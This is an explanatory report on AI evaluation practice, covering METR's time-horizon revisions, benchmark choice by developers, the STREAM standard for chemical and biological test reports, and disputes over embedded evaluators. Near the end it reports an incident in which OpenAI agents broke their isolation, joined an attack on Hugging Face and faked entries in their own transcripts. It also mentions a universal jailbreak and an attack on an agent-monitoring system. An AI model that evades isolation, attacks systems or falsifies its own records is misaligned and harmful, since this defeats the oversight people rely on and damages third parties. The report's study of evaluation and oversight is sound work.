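METR introduced its time-horizon method in March 2025 and revised the set of tasks ten months later in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. It removed or changed tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or they were easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved the tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework.

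METR then reran 14 of its 33 earlier models and published the old and new estimates side by side. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320. The estimate for one 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR said it had not rerun the other 19 because some were no longer publicly available, some very old ones would have needed a substantially different harness, and others had been so far behind the leading models that they would hardly affect the trend.

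Since METR had changed the tasks and the software together, it ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect to find out which change had moved the scores. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes in one and 270 in the other. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, so the software had some effect, but METR attributed most of the revision to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

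The revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, which made progress look faster. The horizon's doubling time, measured since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which it attributes to updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. METR made the revision openly, and its comparison lets readers see the effect, but a written rule for admitting tasks would have left less room for suspicion. If a developer had revised its own test in this way and reported faster progress, readers could reasonably have asked how it picked the 73 tasks.

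On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated time horizons. The fitting procedure had included a penalty on large values of $\beta$, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches the 50% line at a longer task, so their time horizons came out too high. The correction lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR recorded the correction in the dated changelog on its time-horizon page and published a long explanation on 20 March.

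That explanation, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), also examines choices that were not mistakes. The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, but using only METR's private tasks would have given 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% figure for recent models by up to 35%. Allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths might lower the Opus 4.6 figure by 25 to 40%, though METR is very unsure of that range.

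Better results on easy tasks can lower a model's measured time horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on these tasks had made the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve dropped more steeply and reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

With this many defensible choices, an analyst who saw the results first could choose almost any figure between 7 and 12 hours without doing anything plainly wrong. This is a strong reason to fix the analysis in advance. METR's correction is an equally good reason to allow amendments, since a fixed plan would have kept the penalty term and the inflated figures. In its post, METR also tested how well each curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and a curve with a single $\beta$ for all models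 did best. This could be a fair way to choose among curves, because testers who use it can justify a change without referring to any particular model's score.

The best evidence for the developers' side is how quickly the suite became too easy for the strongest models. METR released Time Horizon 1.1 on 29 January 2026, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models could do almost everything in it. In May, METR added the warning about measurements above 16 hours. A law that froze the January version for two years would have left testers with a measure they could no longer use to tell strong models apart.

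A fixed suite also makes it easier to train for the test. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered in 2025. The topic of each was public, so a company could train on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. METR keeps about 85% of its current tasks private. Opus 4.6's results on all tasks differed from its results on the private ones almost entirely because of a few public tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that kind of work. Changing the tasks occasionally is a sound precaution whether or not METR is right.

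### Benchmarks in launch announcements

METR gave reasons for its revisions and included a comparison. Developers choose the tests in their launch announcements much more freely. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the main release announcements of 139 models that 11 companies and research organisations released in 2025. It found 231 benchmarks across 112 of the releases, while the other 27 highlighted none.

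Of those benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was built to evaluate coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cited it presented it as a coding test. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers scored their own models on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had made itself.

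The study found that developers agreed on harder replacement tests much less than they probably would have if they had dropped old tests only because their models had outgrown them. It concludes that the benchmarks developers highlight work as marketing tools as much as scientific ones. Developers also kept using a test with known faults. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular benchmark, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the sample's mentions of that benchmark came after the estimate.

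The study recorded what developers chose but not why, so 63.2% cannot be read as the share of changes that serve marketing. Some of the variation has innocent explanations. A small or specialised model may need its own tests. In 2025 developers were also turning to agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, and all 12 strategic planning benchmarks in the sample dated from that year. A single year's data also could not show a company dropping a test from one year to the next.

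The study also left out model reports, where developers put most of their safety results, and no benchmark in its sample dealt with safety, so it offers little direct evidence about dangerous-capability evaluations. But it does show what many of the same developers do when nothing obliges them to keep the same list of benchmarks or explain a change. That is reason enough not to accept on trust a developer's claim that its methods have moved on.

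Developers' own safety arguments also rely on consistent testing. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the common practice of clearing a new model by showing that it scores consistently lower on relevant benchmarks than an older model already judged safe to release. This argument works only if testers treat both models alike, so the report recommends consistent prompting and testing protocols. It also calls the science "rapidly advancing", describes itself as a snapshot, and expects developers to replace benchmarks that no longer separate strong models. A developer can reasonably believe that tests should be consistent and that they will need to change, but it can't reasonably use last year's model as its evidence of safety while maintaining that no test is stable enough to fix for a year.

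### What to fix and what to amend

Testers can fix the claim in advance without much difficulty, because changing the claim changes the question. They can also fix the scoring rule, including how it treats cheating and refusals, and the method for fitting a curve or calculating an average. The plan should also state the number of attempts. METR's time-horizon page gives six runs per task, while its March post gives eight as typical, and readers should not have to guess which applied to a particular model.

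A minimum is better than an exact specification for the harness and the token budget. The plan can require testers to test every model with a baseline harness and let them add a stronger one if they report both results. It can also set a token budget and a rule for extending it. METR's check on Claude Code is a good example to follow, since METR quadrupled the budget when the model still seemed to be gaining. If the score is still rising after the extension, the report should call it a lower bound.

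Amendments are for things that nobody could reasonably have written into the protocol beforehand, such as a new harness feature, a broken task, a form of cheating the rules didn't cover, a mathematical error or a suite that has become too easy. Drug trials handle changes to a registered plan similarly. Where an amendment could move scores, the testers should run the old and new versions on at least one earlier model, as METR did. Some of METR's gaps arose because developers had withdrawn their earlier models, so a developer that expects its methods to change should keep a few old models available to testers.

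In the invented break-in test, the model solved 9 of 40 tasks after the repair of 9 March, and a score of 10 or more would delay release until the safeguards are stronger. Suppose that on 16 March the developer finishes a compaction feature that customers will get at launch. The plan set a terminal, a notes file and three attempts as the minimum, so the testers write an amendment, add compaction and run the 40 tasks again. The model now solves 12. The plan's claim is about what the model can do at its best, so the score of 12 counts and the release is delayed. The report gives both scores. If the plan had frozen the harness, the developer could have launched after expert probing, based on a test of a weaker system than its customers would have.

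Amendments that weaken a test need more scrutiny than those that strengthen it. A developer that wants to remove a tool, drop a hard task or raise the threshold of 10 after the testers have seen a score may have a good reason, such as a broken task. But the change would also be convenient for the developer, so the original score should stay in the report next to the new one, and someone outside the developer should agree to the change before it affects the release.

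## Hazardous details and the STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests

The hazard objection is strongest for chemical and biological tests, because an outsider who checks a change to a test has to read the test, and some of that material could help somebody make a weapon. To find out whether a model can solve problems in dangerous laboratory work, testers need questions about that work and an answer key. Specialists write the key and, in a careful test, other specialists correct it, so a developer that published the whole test would be giving out reliable instructions.

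A report can also do harm without containing any instructions. If it states that a named model beats most specialists at one kind of laboratory question and that its safeguards rarely stop it from answering, a person with bad intentions learns which model to try. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) warns that a report may raise awareness of how people could misuse AI, and so add to the risk that the test was meant to measure. It calls this an attention hazard.

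The attention hazard objection is harder to limit than the information hazard objection, because almost any alarming result attracts attention. A developer could use it to justify withholding everything except good news, though the Forum does not go nearly that far.

### What the developers' own body would publish

The Forum divides the contents of a biological test report among three audiences. It drew up this division after discussions with experts and describes it as preliminary thinking across its member companies. It advises sharing an item more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe.

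| Audience | What the Forum would let them see |
|---|---|
| The public | The question under study, the broad scientific field, the type of test, one example question with dangerous parts removed, the background of any human participants, human scores, the main results and the limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Full threat models (who might attack, and how), detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and how testers enhanced the model |
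| The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets |

The public row is useful evidence because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the Forum. It lists what the developers' own representatives believe a company can usually publish at little risk. This includes an example question with the hazardous part, such as the name of a virus, blanked out. It also includes the scores of people who took the same test, because readers need them to interpret the model's score and publishing them probably wouldn't increase the risk.

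Many of the experts the Forum consulted thought developers should publish their elicitation methods, meaning how they had enhanced a model for a test. There was too little consensus, so the Forum put those details in the trusted row. It suggests that a developer could still tell the public how many hours the work took, or name general methods such as giving the model tools.

The result of a test also affects how much the Forum would publish. Some experts argued that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks an ability, since outsiders need to check that claim and a test the model fails gives an attacker little useful information. If the model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something like the overall level of risk.

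Withholding hazardous details is reasonable, but readers can draw conclusions from what a report omits. For example, if a developer prints a sample question only when its model does badly, readers can infer from a missing question that the model did well. A standard report would reduce this problem by keeping the same headings every time and requiring a reason for each blank.

The Forum treats some secrecy as temporary. Testers can share a model's weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A dangerous fact about a pathogen remains unsafe to publish after that time, because updating the model doesn't make the fact less dangerous.

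The Forum's advice on naming models is less clear. It recommends naming the tested model if the public can already use it, because outside security experts could then help. It also advises against naming a model whose exploitable weakness could significantly increase biological risk. A developer that finds such a weakness in a model it has already released could use this advice to justify either naming the model or withholding its name.

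In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) also supports withholding some test questions because published ones can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. It calls for transparency by default but would withhold more material where the contents are dangerous. Instead of dangerous questions, evaluators could publish a description of how they built and checked the set, perhaps with synthetic examples.

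A synthetic example is a harmless question written in the style of the real ones. It gives an attacker nothing to reconstruct, whereas a knowledgeable reader might partly fill in what was removed from a redacted question. But a synthetic question never appeared in the test, so readers have to trust the evaluator's claim that it resembles the real ones.

### The 28 criteria

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) appeared in August 2025. People at METR, SecureBio, GovAI (an AI governance research institute) and other organisations designed *STREAM (ChemBio)* in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

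STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Three cover the threat being tested, nine how testers built and scored the test, three elicitation, three the model's results, five the comparison with humans or another baseline, and five the developer's conclusions. Some criteria are alternatives, so a developer that uses human graders can skip the three on automatic grading, and one that reports human scores can skip the two on why it has none. At most 23 criteria therefore apply to a test with one kind of grader.

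Anyone can grade a model report against the STREAM criteria, giving one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets and zero for the rest. STREAM considers a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it meets every criterion, which is a demanding standard.

Only five of the 28 criteria explicitly allow developers to leave out sensitive material. They cover the sample question, the prompt for an automatic grader, the methods for bypassing safeguards, the elicitation details and the account of disagreements among the testers. The others mostly cover details such as the number of questions, the answer format, the graders' qualifications and the margin of error, which would be of little use to an attacker. The standard also lets a developer withhold any item if an independent body vouches for it, because a hazard could appear somewhere the designers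 did not expect.

Before drafting, the designers set four goals, two of which respond to developers' objections. To avoid unnecessary burdens, they wrote sample answers, found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and provided a three-page template. To avoid sensitive or hazardous disclosures, which include both dangerous details and proprietary methods, they removed or adapted criteria that biosecurity experts, evaluators and people familiar with company testing had flagged.

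The remaining goals were to prevent superficial compliance and limit subjective judgement. The designers replaced vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. Five people then used a late draft of the standard to grade two recent model reports, and the designers clarified the wording in response to their feedback.

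STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a model attempts alone. It doesn't fully cover uplift studies, in which some participants do a task with a model's help and others do it without. The Forum would keep the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or entirely private. In preliminary advice on these studies, STREAM's designers ask evaluators to disclose as much about the task as they safely can.

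This disagreement depends partly on the task. Researchers can ask participants to make a harmless substance that resembles the dangerous one, which makes the protocol much safer to publish. The test is then less realistic, since the substitute may be easier or harder to work with than the dangerous substance.

### A sample question with the dangerous parts removed

STREAM shows how redaction could work, using an invented question about altering a dangerous organism. The example blacks out the organism and the trait but leaves visible the four things the answer must contain and the kind of laboratory the model may assume.

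The sample answer is mostly blank, but labels describe what is missing and roughly how long it is, such as four protocol steps of about 600 words. A note places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty within the test.

Readers learn from this that the test requires a long, organised answer rather than a choice from a short list, and that the example is about as hard as the typical question. Only someone who has seen the original can judge whether the answer key is correct or whether the task matters for making a weapon.

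### Attestation step by step

Under STREAM, a developer can withhold a detail without losing credit if it takes the following steps.

1. The developer identifies a detail that it considers too sensitive to print, for example the full text of the questions.
2. It gives that detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute.
3. It leaves the detail out of the model report and confirms there that the independent body has received it.
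4. The independent body provides a statement about the withheld detail, and the developer includes the statement in the report.

How much an attestation is worth to readers depends on the statement in the fourth step, and STREAM does not prescribe its wording.

If a private test had 50 questions, the institute could report that it read all 50, judged that 41 matched the threat named in the report, found two errors in the answer key and checked that the developer had corrected them before scoring. It could also list what it didn't examine. A statement that the institute reviewed the materials and found them appropriate would tell readers almost nothing by comparison. Neither statement contains anything an attacker could use.

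The same approach works for elicitation. A developer may not want to publish the exact prompts that drew the best performance from its model, but an evaluator who has read them can state how hard the testers tried, whether they used current methods, and whether an ordinary attacker could have done better.

STREAM is less strict about attacks on safeguards. A footnote allows a developer to omit the details if it has shared them with at least one third party, but doesn't mention a published statement. Without one, readers would know that a third party had seen the details but not what it thought of them. The standard's general rule does require a statement, and the next version could easily repeat that requirement in the footnote.

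### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. The companies released these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so a gap in one does not mean that the developer broke a rule it had accepted. All three researchers also helped to write STREAM.

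The researchers chose these reports, one per company, because the reports were among the most detailed at the time. Two researchers independently graded most of the tests, then all three discussed each judgement and voted in the few cases where they still disagreed. Only one researcher graded the Gemini report at first, though all three reviewed it later. Before finalising their assessments, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and invited objections.

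For each of the 23 criteria, the researchers recorded the best grade that any test in any report received. The best grade was full marks for eight criteria and partial marks for another eight. No report met the other seven, even partly.

Individual tests scored much lower than this combined record. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The counts were 8 of 22 for another OpenAI test, 11 of 23 for Anthropic's best-documented test and 5 of 19 for Google's. Every company already published something that another left out, so each could improve its reports a good deal by copying its rivals.

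Reed and colleagues acknowledge that three reports from a few months of 2025 may not represent current practice, or even the usual practice of these companies. The comparison also covered only chemical and biological benchmarks, and other reasonable graders might have scored some items differently. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time. The results are still good evidence of what three leading developers considered publishable in 2025.

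Of the seven criteria that nobody met, Reed and colleagues highlight example questions, full descriptions of elicitation, and concrete conditions that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The table lists these alongside two items that at least one company published and at least one omitted.

| Item missing from at least one report | Objection that could explain it | A narrower remedy |
|---|---|---|
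| Example question and answer | Hazardous details | One redacted question, or an attestation |
| Full description of elicitation | Hazardous details for attack methods, trade secrets for the harness | Publish the effort and the limits, and show the rest to an outside body |
| Conditions that would change the conclusion | Changing methods | An indicative list, written early and open to amendment |
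| Human scores that were already public | None | Copy them and note any difference between the tests |
| Margin of error | None | Publish it |

The objection that details are hazardous is strongest for example questions. The Claude Opus 4 report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, and publishing all 33 with answers would have been reckless. But Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the questions tested factual recall, reasoning or planning, or whether the answers were summaries or precise technical instructions. Publishing one redacted question would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

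OpenAI had already published redacted questions of this kind in a 2024 study of AI and biological threats. The Forum recommended the practice in March 2025, about four weeks before OpenAI released the o3 report. The hazard objection therefore justifies redacting parts of a question, but not leaving out examples entirely. Concern about contaminating training data doesn't justify that omission either, since publishing one question does little damage to a large test.

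A developer may also leave out the answer because it doesn't have one. SecureBio, for example, does not give companies the solutions to the private tests it runs for them. The evaluator would then have to supply the redacted example, and STREAM suggests that outside evaluators fill in the parts of a report they know best.

Developers have reason to withhold some details of elicitation. A working method for getting past a model's safeguards is hazardous, and a company may have spent a lot of money on its harness. Neither concern applies to the number of attempts, the token limit or the hours staff spent. STREAM's invented example reports six researchers working for eight weeks, a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer and five attempts at each question. An attacker learns little from those figures, but a reader can use them to judge whether the testers made a serious effort. A developer that withholds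 all its elicitation details because some prompts are dangerous is withholding too much.

None of the developers' objections explains why Google omitted human scores. The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with humans. Reed and colleagues looked up the expert scores in published papers and added them to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the human experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

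Google could have copied those numbers with almost no effort, and they reveal none of Google's secrets and no dangerous details. On the virology test, however, the humans had answered a harder version than the model, so the comparison favored Gemini. A developer could fairly omit the score for that reason, and STREAM allows this if the developer explains it in writing.

Google published margins of error for the virology test, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not. These gaps probably reflect habit more than any of the five objections.

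### One virology test in two formats

Some harmless details change the meaning of a score. In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a model must find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one answer from several. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested that the newer model was no better at such troubleshooting.

SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which a model gets credit only if it identifies every correct answer. In SecureBio's tests with this format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

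Guessing helps much less in the harder format. With five options and one correct answer, a blind guess succeeds 20% of the time. If any combination of the five could be correct, there are 31 possible answers, and a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. Models can also often eliminate wrong options without understanding the problem. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling at 59%, meaning a better model could not have scored higher.

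The two pairs of scores are not perfectly comparable because OpenAI had used an early version of the test with a slightly different set of questions, which may explain some of the difference. OpenAI's report also gave no margin of error, so readers couldn't judge how close the two scores of 59% really were.

The choice of version could seriously affect a safety decision. In the usual comparison with an older model that the developer has already cleared, o3 would have passed on the easier version and failed on the harder one.

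OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report came out. OpenAI did state in the report which format it had used for the virology test, and it clearly explained why it had replaced multiple choice with open-ended answers on another test, ProtocolQA. But it did not say how the virology test's format might affect the scores. Nobody could have misused a sentence about this, and readers would have known that the tie between o1 and o3 might not mean the models were equally capable.

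### Stating in advance what would change the conclusion

One STREAM criterion comes close to requiring a fixed protocol. A developer must say what results would have led it to judge the model more dangerous, and for full credit it must also say whether it registered those conditions beforehand, either publicly or with a credible outside body.

The hazard objection is weak here because a private filing is enough. The developers' better argument is that such conditions are hard to write, because testers weigh benchmarks, expert opinion, uplift studies and attempts to break the safeguards, and the science of interpreting this evidence is young. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to prefer an overall judgement, and that such a judgement is hard to register in advance.

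STREAM's invented example shows what developers would have to write. The imaginary company tells the British and American AI institutes that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five things happen:

- the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks
- it raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points
- testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time
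- the threat rises sharply in four or more internal scenarios
- more than half of an expert panel calls for stronger protections

Suppose a model beats the experts on two benchmarks but narrowly misses the other four conditions. It raises novices' success by 29 points, testers get past its safeguards 39% of the time, three scenarios look much worse, and exactly half of the panel wants stronger protections. Its risk level stays the same because it has met only one of the five conditions. Another model beats the experts on the same two benchmarks, raises novices' success by exactly 30 points, has its safeguards bypassed exactly 40% of the time, and worries nobody on the panel. Its risk level rises because it has met three conditions, though most specialists would probably worry more about the first model.

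That is a fair criticism of mechanical rules, but it doesn't show that developers should write no conditions. Reed and colleagues propose a list of results that would indicate a higher risk, which the company could depart from if it explained why. In the first case, it could raise the risk level anyway and point to the four near misses. In the second, it could keep the level unchanged, but it would have to defend that decision to people who knew that three conditions had been met. Without a list, it could decide either way and call the decision a matter of judgement.

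Developers were already doing parts of this in 2025. OpenAI had internal indicative thresholds, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark without explaining how the results would combine into a verdict. Neither company can therefore claim that thresholds are impossible to write. OpenAI would mainly have had to share its thresholds, and Anthropic would have had to add a few sentences about how it weighs the results.

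Developers can also set conditions for a single test. In another of STREAM's examples, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Because the test is much easier than real laboratory work, a model's score below 60% is strong evidence that it lacks the ability. A score above 60% only means that more testing is needed, since someone who does well on such questions may still be useless in a laboratory. If the developer says this beforehand, it can't later dismiss a pass as trivial or present a narrow failure as proof of broader safety.

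### Reports and attestations in 2026

OpenAI still used some of the same biological tests a year after o3. Its model report for GPT-5.5 names seven that it ran itself, including the open-ended ProtocolQA and a test of practical laboratory knowledge that had also appeared in the o3 report. The report also covers outside evaluations by SecureBio and by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre. OpenAI evidently does not think it dangerous to name the tests or the outside evaluators.

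SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter switched off and published its own results. It found that the model exceeded all the expert human scores on its knowledge tests, and it called the results on longer, task-based tests strong but less conclusive. SecureBio, which works on preventing biological attacks, published the comparison with experts without printing the questions, although the attention hazard might seem to rule out such a statement.

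SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which covers a later model, shows how an evaluator can describe a more delicate finding. Its public summary says that one version of the model found a way past certain systems that screen DNA orders, but that a malicious actor would find the approach inconvenient in practice. Policymakers learn that the screening has a gap and roughly how serious it is, but not how to exploit it.

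SecureBio says it withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property. It identifies hazardous material by consulting academics, civil society groups and governments, or by checking whether the material belongs to BioTIER, a set of material that models should refuse to provide. Developers may not redact SecureBio's results to conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding, and SecureBio tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

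Readers still can't tell from such a policy why a particular passage is missing. Anthropic's list of reasons for redacting its risk reports has the same drawback. A standard report could fix this by requiring a short label on each redaction, such as "Removed: hazardous" or "Removed: commercial". A company that labeled an ordinary business secret as hazardous would risk embarrassment when an outside reader saw the full text.

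No developer seems to have published an attestation in the form STREAM describes, though a short statement deep in a long model report is easy to miss. None of the three reports from spring 2025 had one that could replace a sample question or the full elicitation details. Reed and colleagues would have counted a withheld item as disclosed if a third party had vouched for it, but no report met the criterion for either item.

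SecureBio's statements about redactions come closest to attestation, except that SecureBio is vouching for its own withheld material. The statements are still useful because SecureBio does not accept funding that depends on its results or let developers control its analysis. If a developer designed and ran the test itself, someone else would have to read the withheld material.

The need for that reader has grown as models have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" for biological and chemical risk. A developer that does this no longer has to prove that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so the exact test questions matter less. It has to show that its safeguards work, and the most convincing evidence is a detailed account of the attacks that testers tried, including any that succeeded, which is also the information that attackers would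 most like to have.

The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and could have attested to its seriousness without publishing the method. But the institute had been unable to verify OpenAI's fix, so it could not have attested that the fix worked. An outside body that attests to safeguards therefore needs access to the finished system as well as the withheld pages.

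## Trade secrets and the 2026 dispute over what outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators who read the pages a developer withholds from the public and test its finished system also learn a good deal about how the developer works. In 2026 evaluators began doing this inside the companies' offices, and they soon disagreed with the companies about who should decide what the public could read.

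*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing evaluators inside AI companies, partly because tests of a finished model cannot show how well the company monitors and restricts it internally.

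### Promises in September, bargaining in October

In an essay in September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge of employee-level access on 12 September, and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". In an open letter the same month, evaluators listed control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as their minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

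On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. The two people said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one unnamed person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

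Both companies replied on the record. Anthropic said the claim did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

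Neither company fully denied the claim. Anthropic disputed it for some of its discussions and confirmed an approval right in others. OpenAI's answer doesn't show how much it wanted to redact, because a company can remove much of a text without having to approve all of it. The unnamed sources and the companies may therefore have been describing the same negotiations accurately.

A contract that Reuters saw is better evidence than either account. It could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Reuters noted that such terms are routine in technology companies' contracts. But publishing is much of the reason for hiring an evaluator, whereas an ordinary supplier has no duty to tell the public what it saw.

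The companies also choose their evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Evaluators who fear losing access may soften their reports before any lawyer reads them.

### What a company could lose

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names "compute or training information" as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish.

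A rival would have good reason to want information about computing power and training. Suppose a company has found, after many expensive failures, that its models improve most when they practise on week-long tasks. A competitor who learned this from a safety report could copy the method without going through the same expensive failures. Details of a model's architecture (the design of the network itself) are valuable for the same reason.

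According to Reuters' unnamed sources, the companies also fear that evaluators who work inside one company could take its knowledge to a rival. This could happen even if the evaluator took no files, because someone who has watched one company solve a training problem may recognise the same problem at the next company and find it hard not to help.

One of those sources described two safeguards under discussion. Company employees would observe the evaluators as they worked, and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. Charnock and Williams's team suggests more:

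- keeping evaluators physically away from operations unrelated to their work
- limiting what they can take off the premises
- vetting them before they start
- requiring a cooling-off period before they join a competitor

The fear that evaluators will remember trade secrets is a good reason for escorts and cooling-off periods but not for control over publication, because editing a report does not change what an evaluator remembers. Only secrets that would appear in the report can justify that control.

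Banning evaluators from working at two companies could also do harm if the ban applied to whole organisations. METR has assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it could not have compared them if working at one had barred it from the others. Applying the ban only to individual staff would protect most of the same knowledge.

Companies may want to hide information that is not a trade secret. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may fear that embedded evaluators will uncover improprieties and expose the company to legal or reputational harm. A broad confidentiality clause can cover such findings too, because they are nonpublic.

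The hardest disputes concern facts that are both valuable to a rival and necessary for judging risk. Another unnamed person, who knew of the companies' past dealings with evaluators, told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For instance, a competitor can use an agent's time limit to learn how much computing power the company gives the agent, while a safety researcher can use it to learn how long the agent has to plan an attack.

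### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how the companies and evaluators handled this overlap in one case. It covers the July attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated on OpenAI's premises.

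The investigators had planned to stay two days. They began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions, and OpenAI added about 200 more. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data was. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

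The investigators could not run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves.

The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had successfully faked entries in their own transcripts, which happened in about 7% of those reviewed. A report based on the planned two days would have missed this.

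The investigators' freedom to describe gaps in their data seems to have helped them get more of it. On 3 August they told OpenAI they would be happy to go ahead with the data they had if they could state its limits clearly. OpenAI agreed because assembling more would take time. In their next draft, the investigators warned that the transcripts probably contained a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked, put the share at roughly 30%, and offered a fuller set. It may simply have wanted a better report, but it also knew that the published version would describe what was missing.

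Under the terms, METR could describe the scope of its work and the conditions attached to it, and OpenAI could redact anything else that was nonpublic. Read literally, this allowed OpenAI to remove METR's findings, since they were not yet public, but OpenAI removed much less than that.

| What OpenAI withheld | What METR published instead | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| All but 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning; the private report had over 100 | Marked paraphrases of many others | Exact wording, and at least one excerpt that METR was too unsure of to paraphrase |
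| The agents' exact budgets and some other quantities | Labels such as "large budget", and the fact that some agents could run for many days | An idea of how much computing power a similar attack would need |
| Some context on how OpenAI trained and used the main model | OpenAI's statement that it was a research model not intended for production | Help in judging whether later models could behave the same way |
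| Part of the method for estimating how much activity the transcripts lacked | The estimate, and a separate check on it | Very little |

METR marked these as redactions for intellectual property. It also left out some third-party services that nobody had publicly linked to the incident, which protects the services more than it protects OpenAI.

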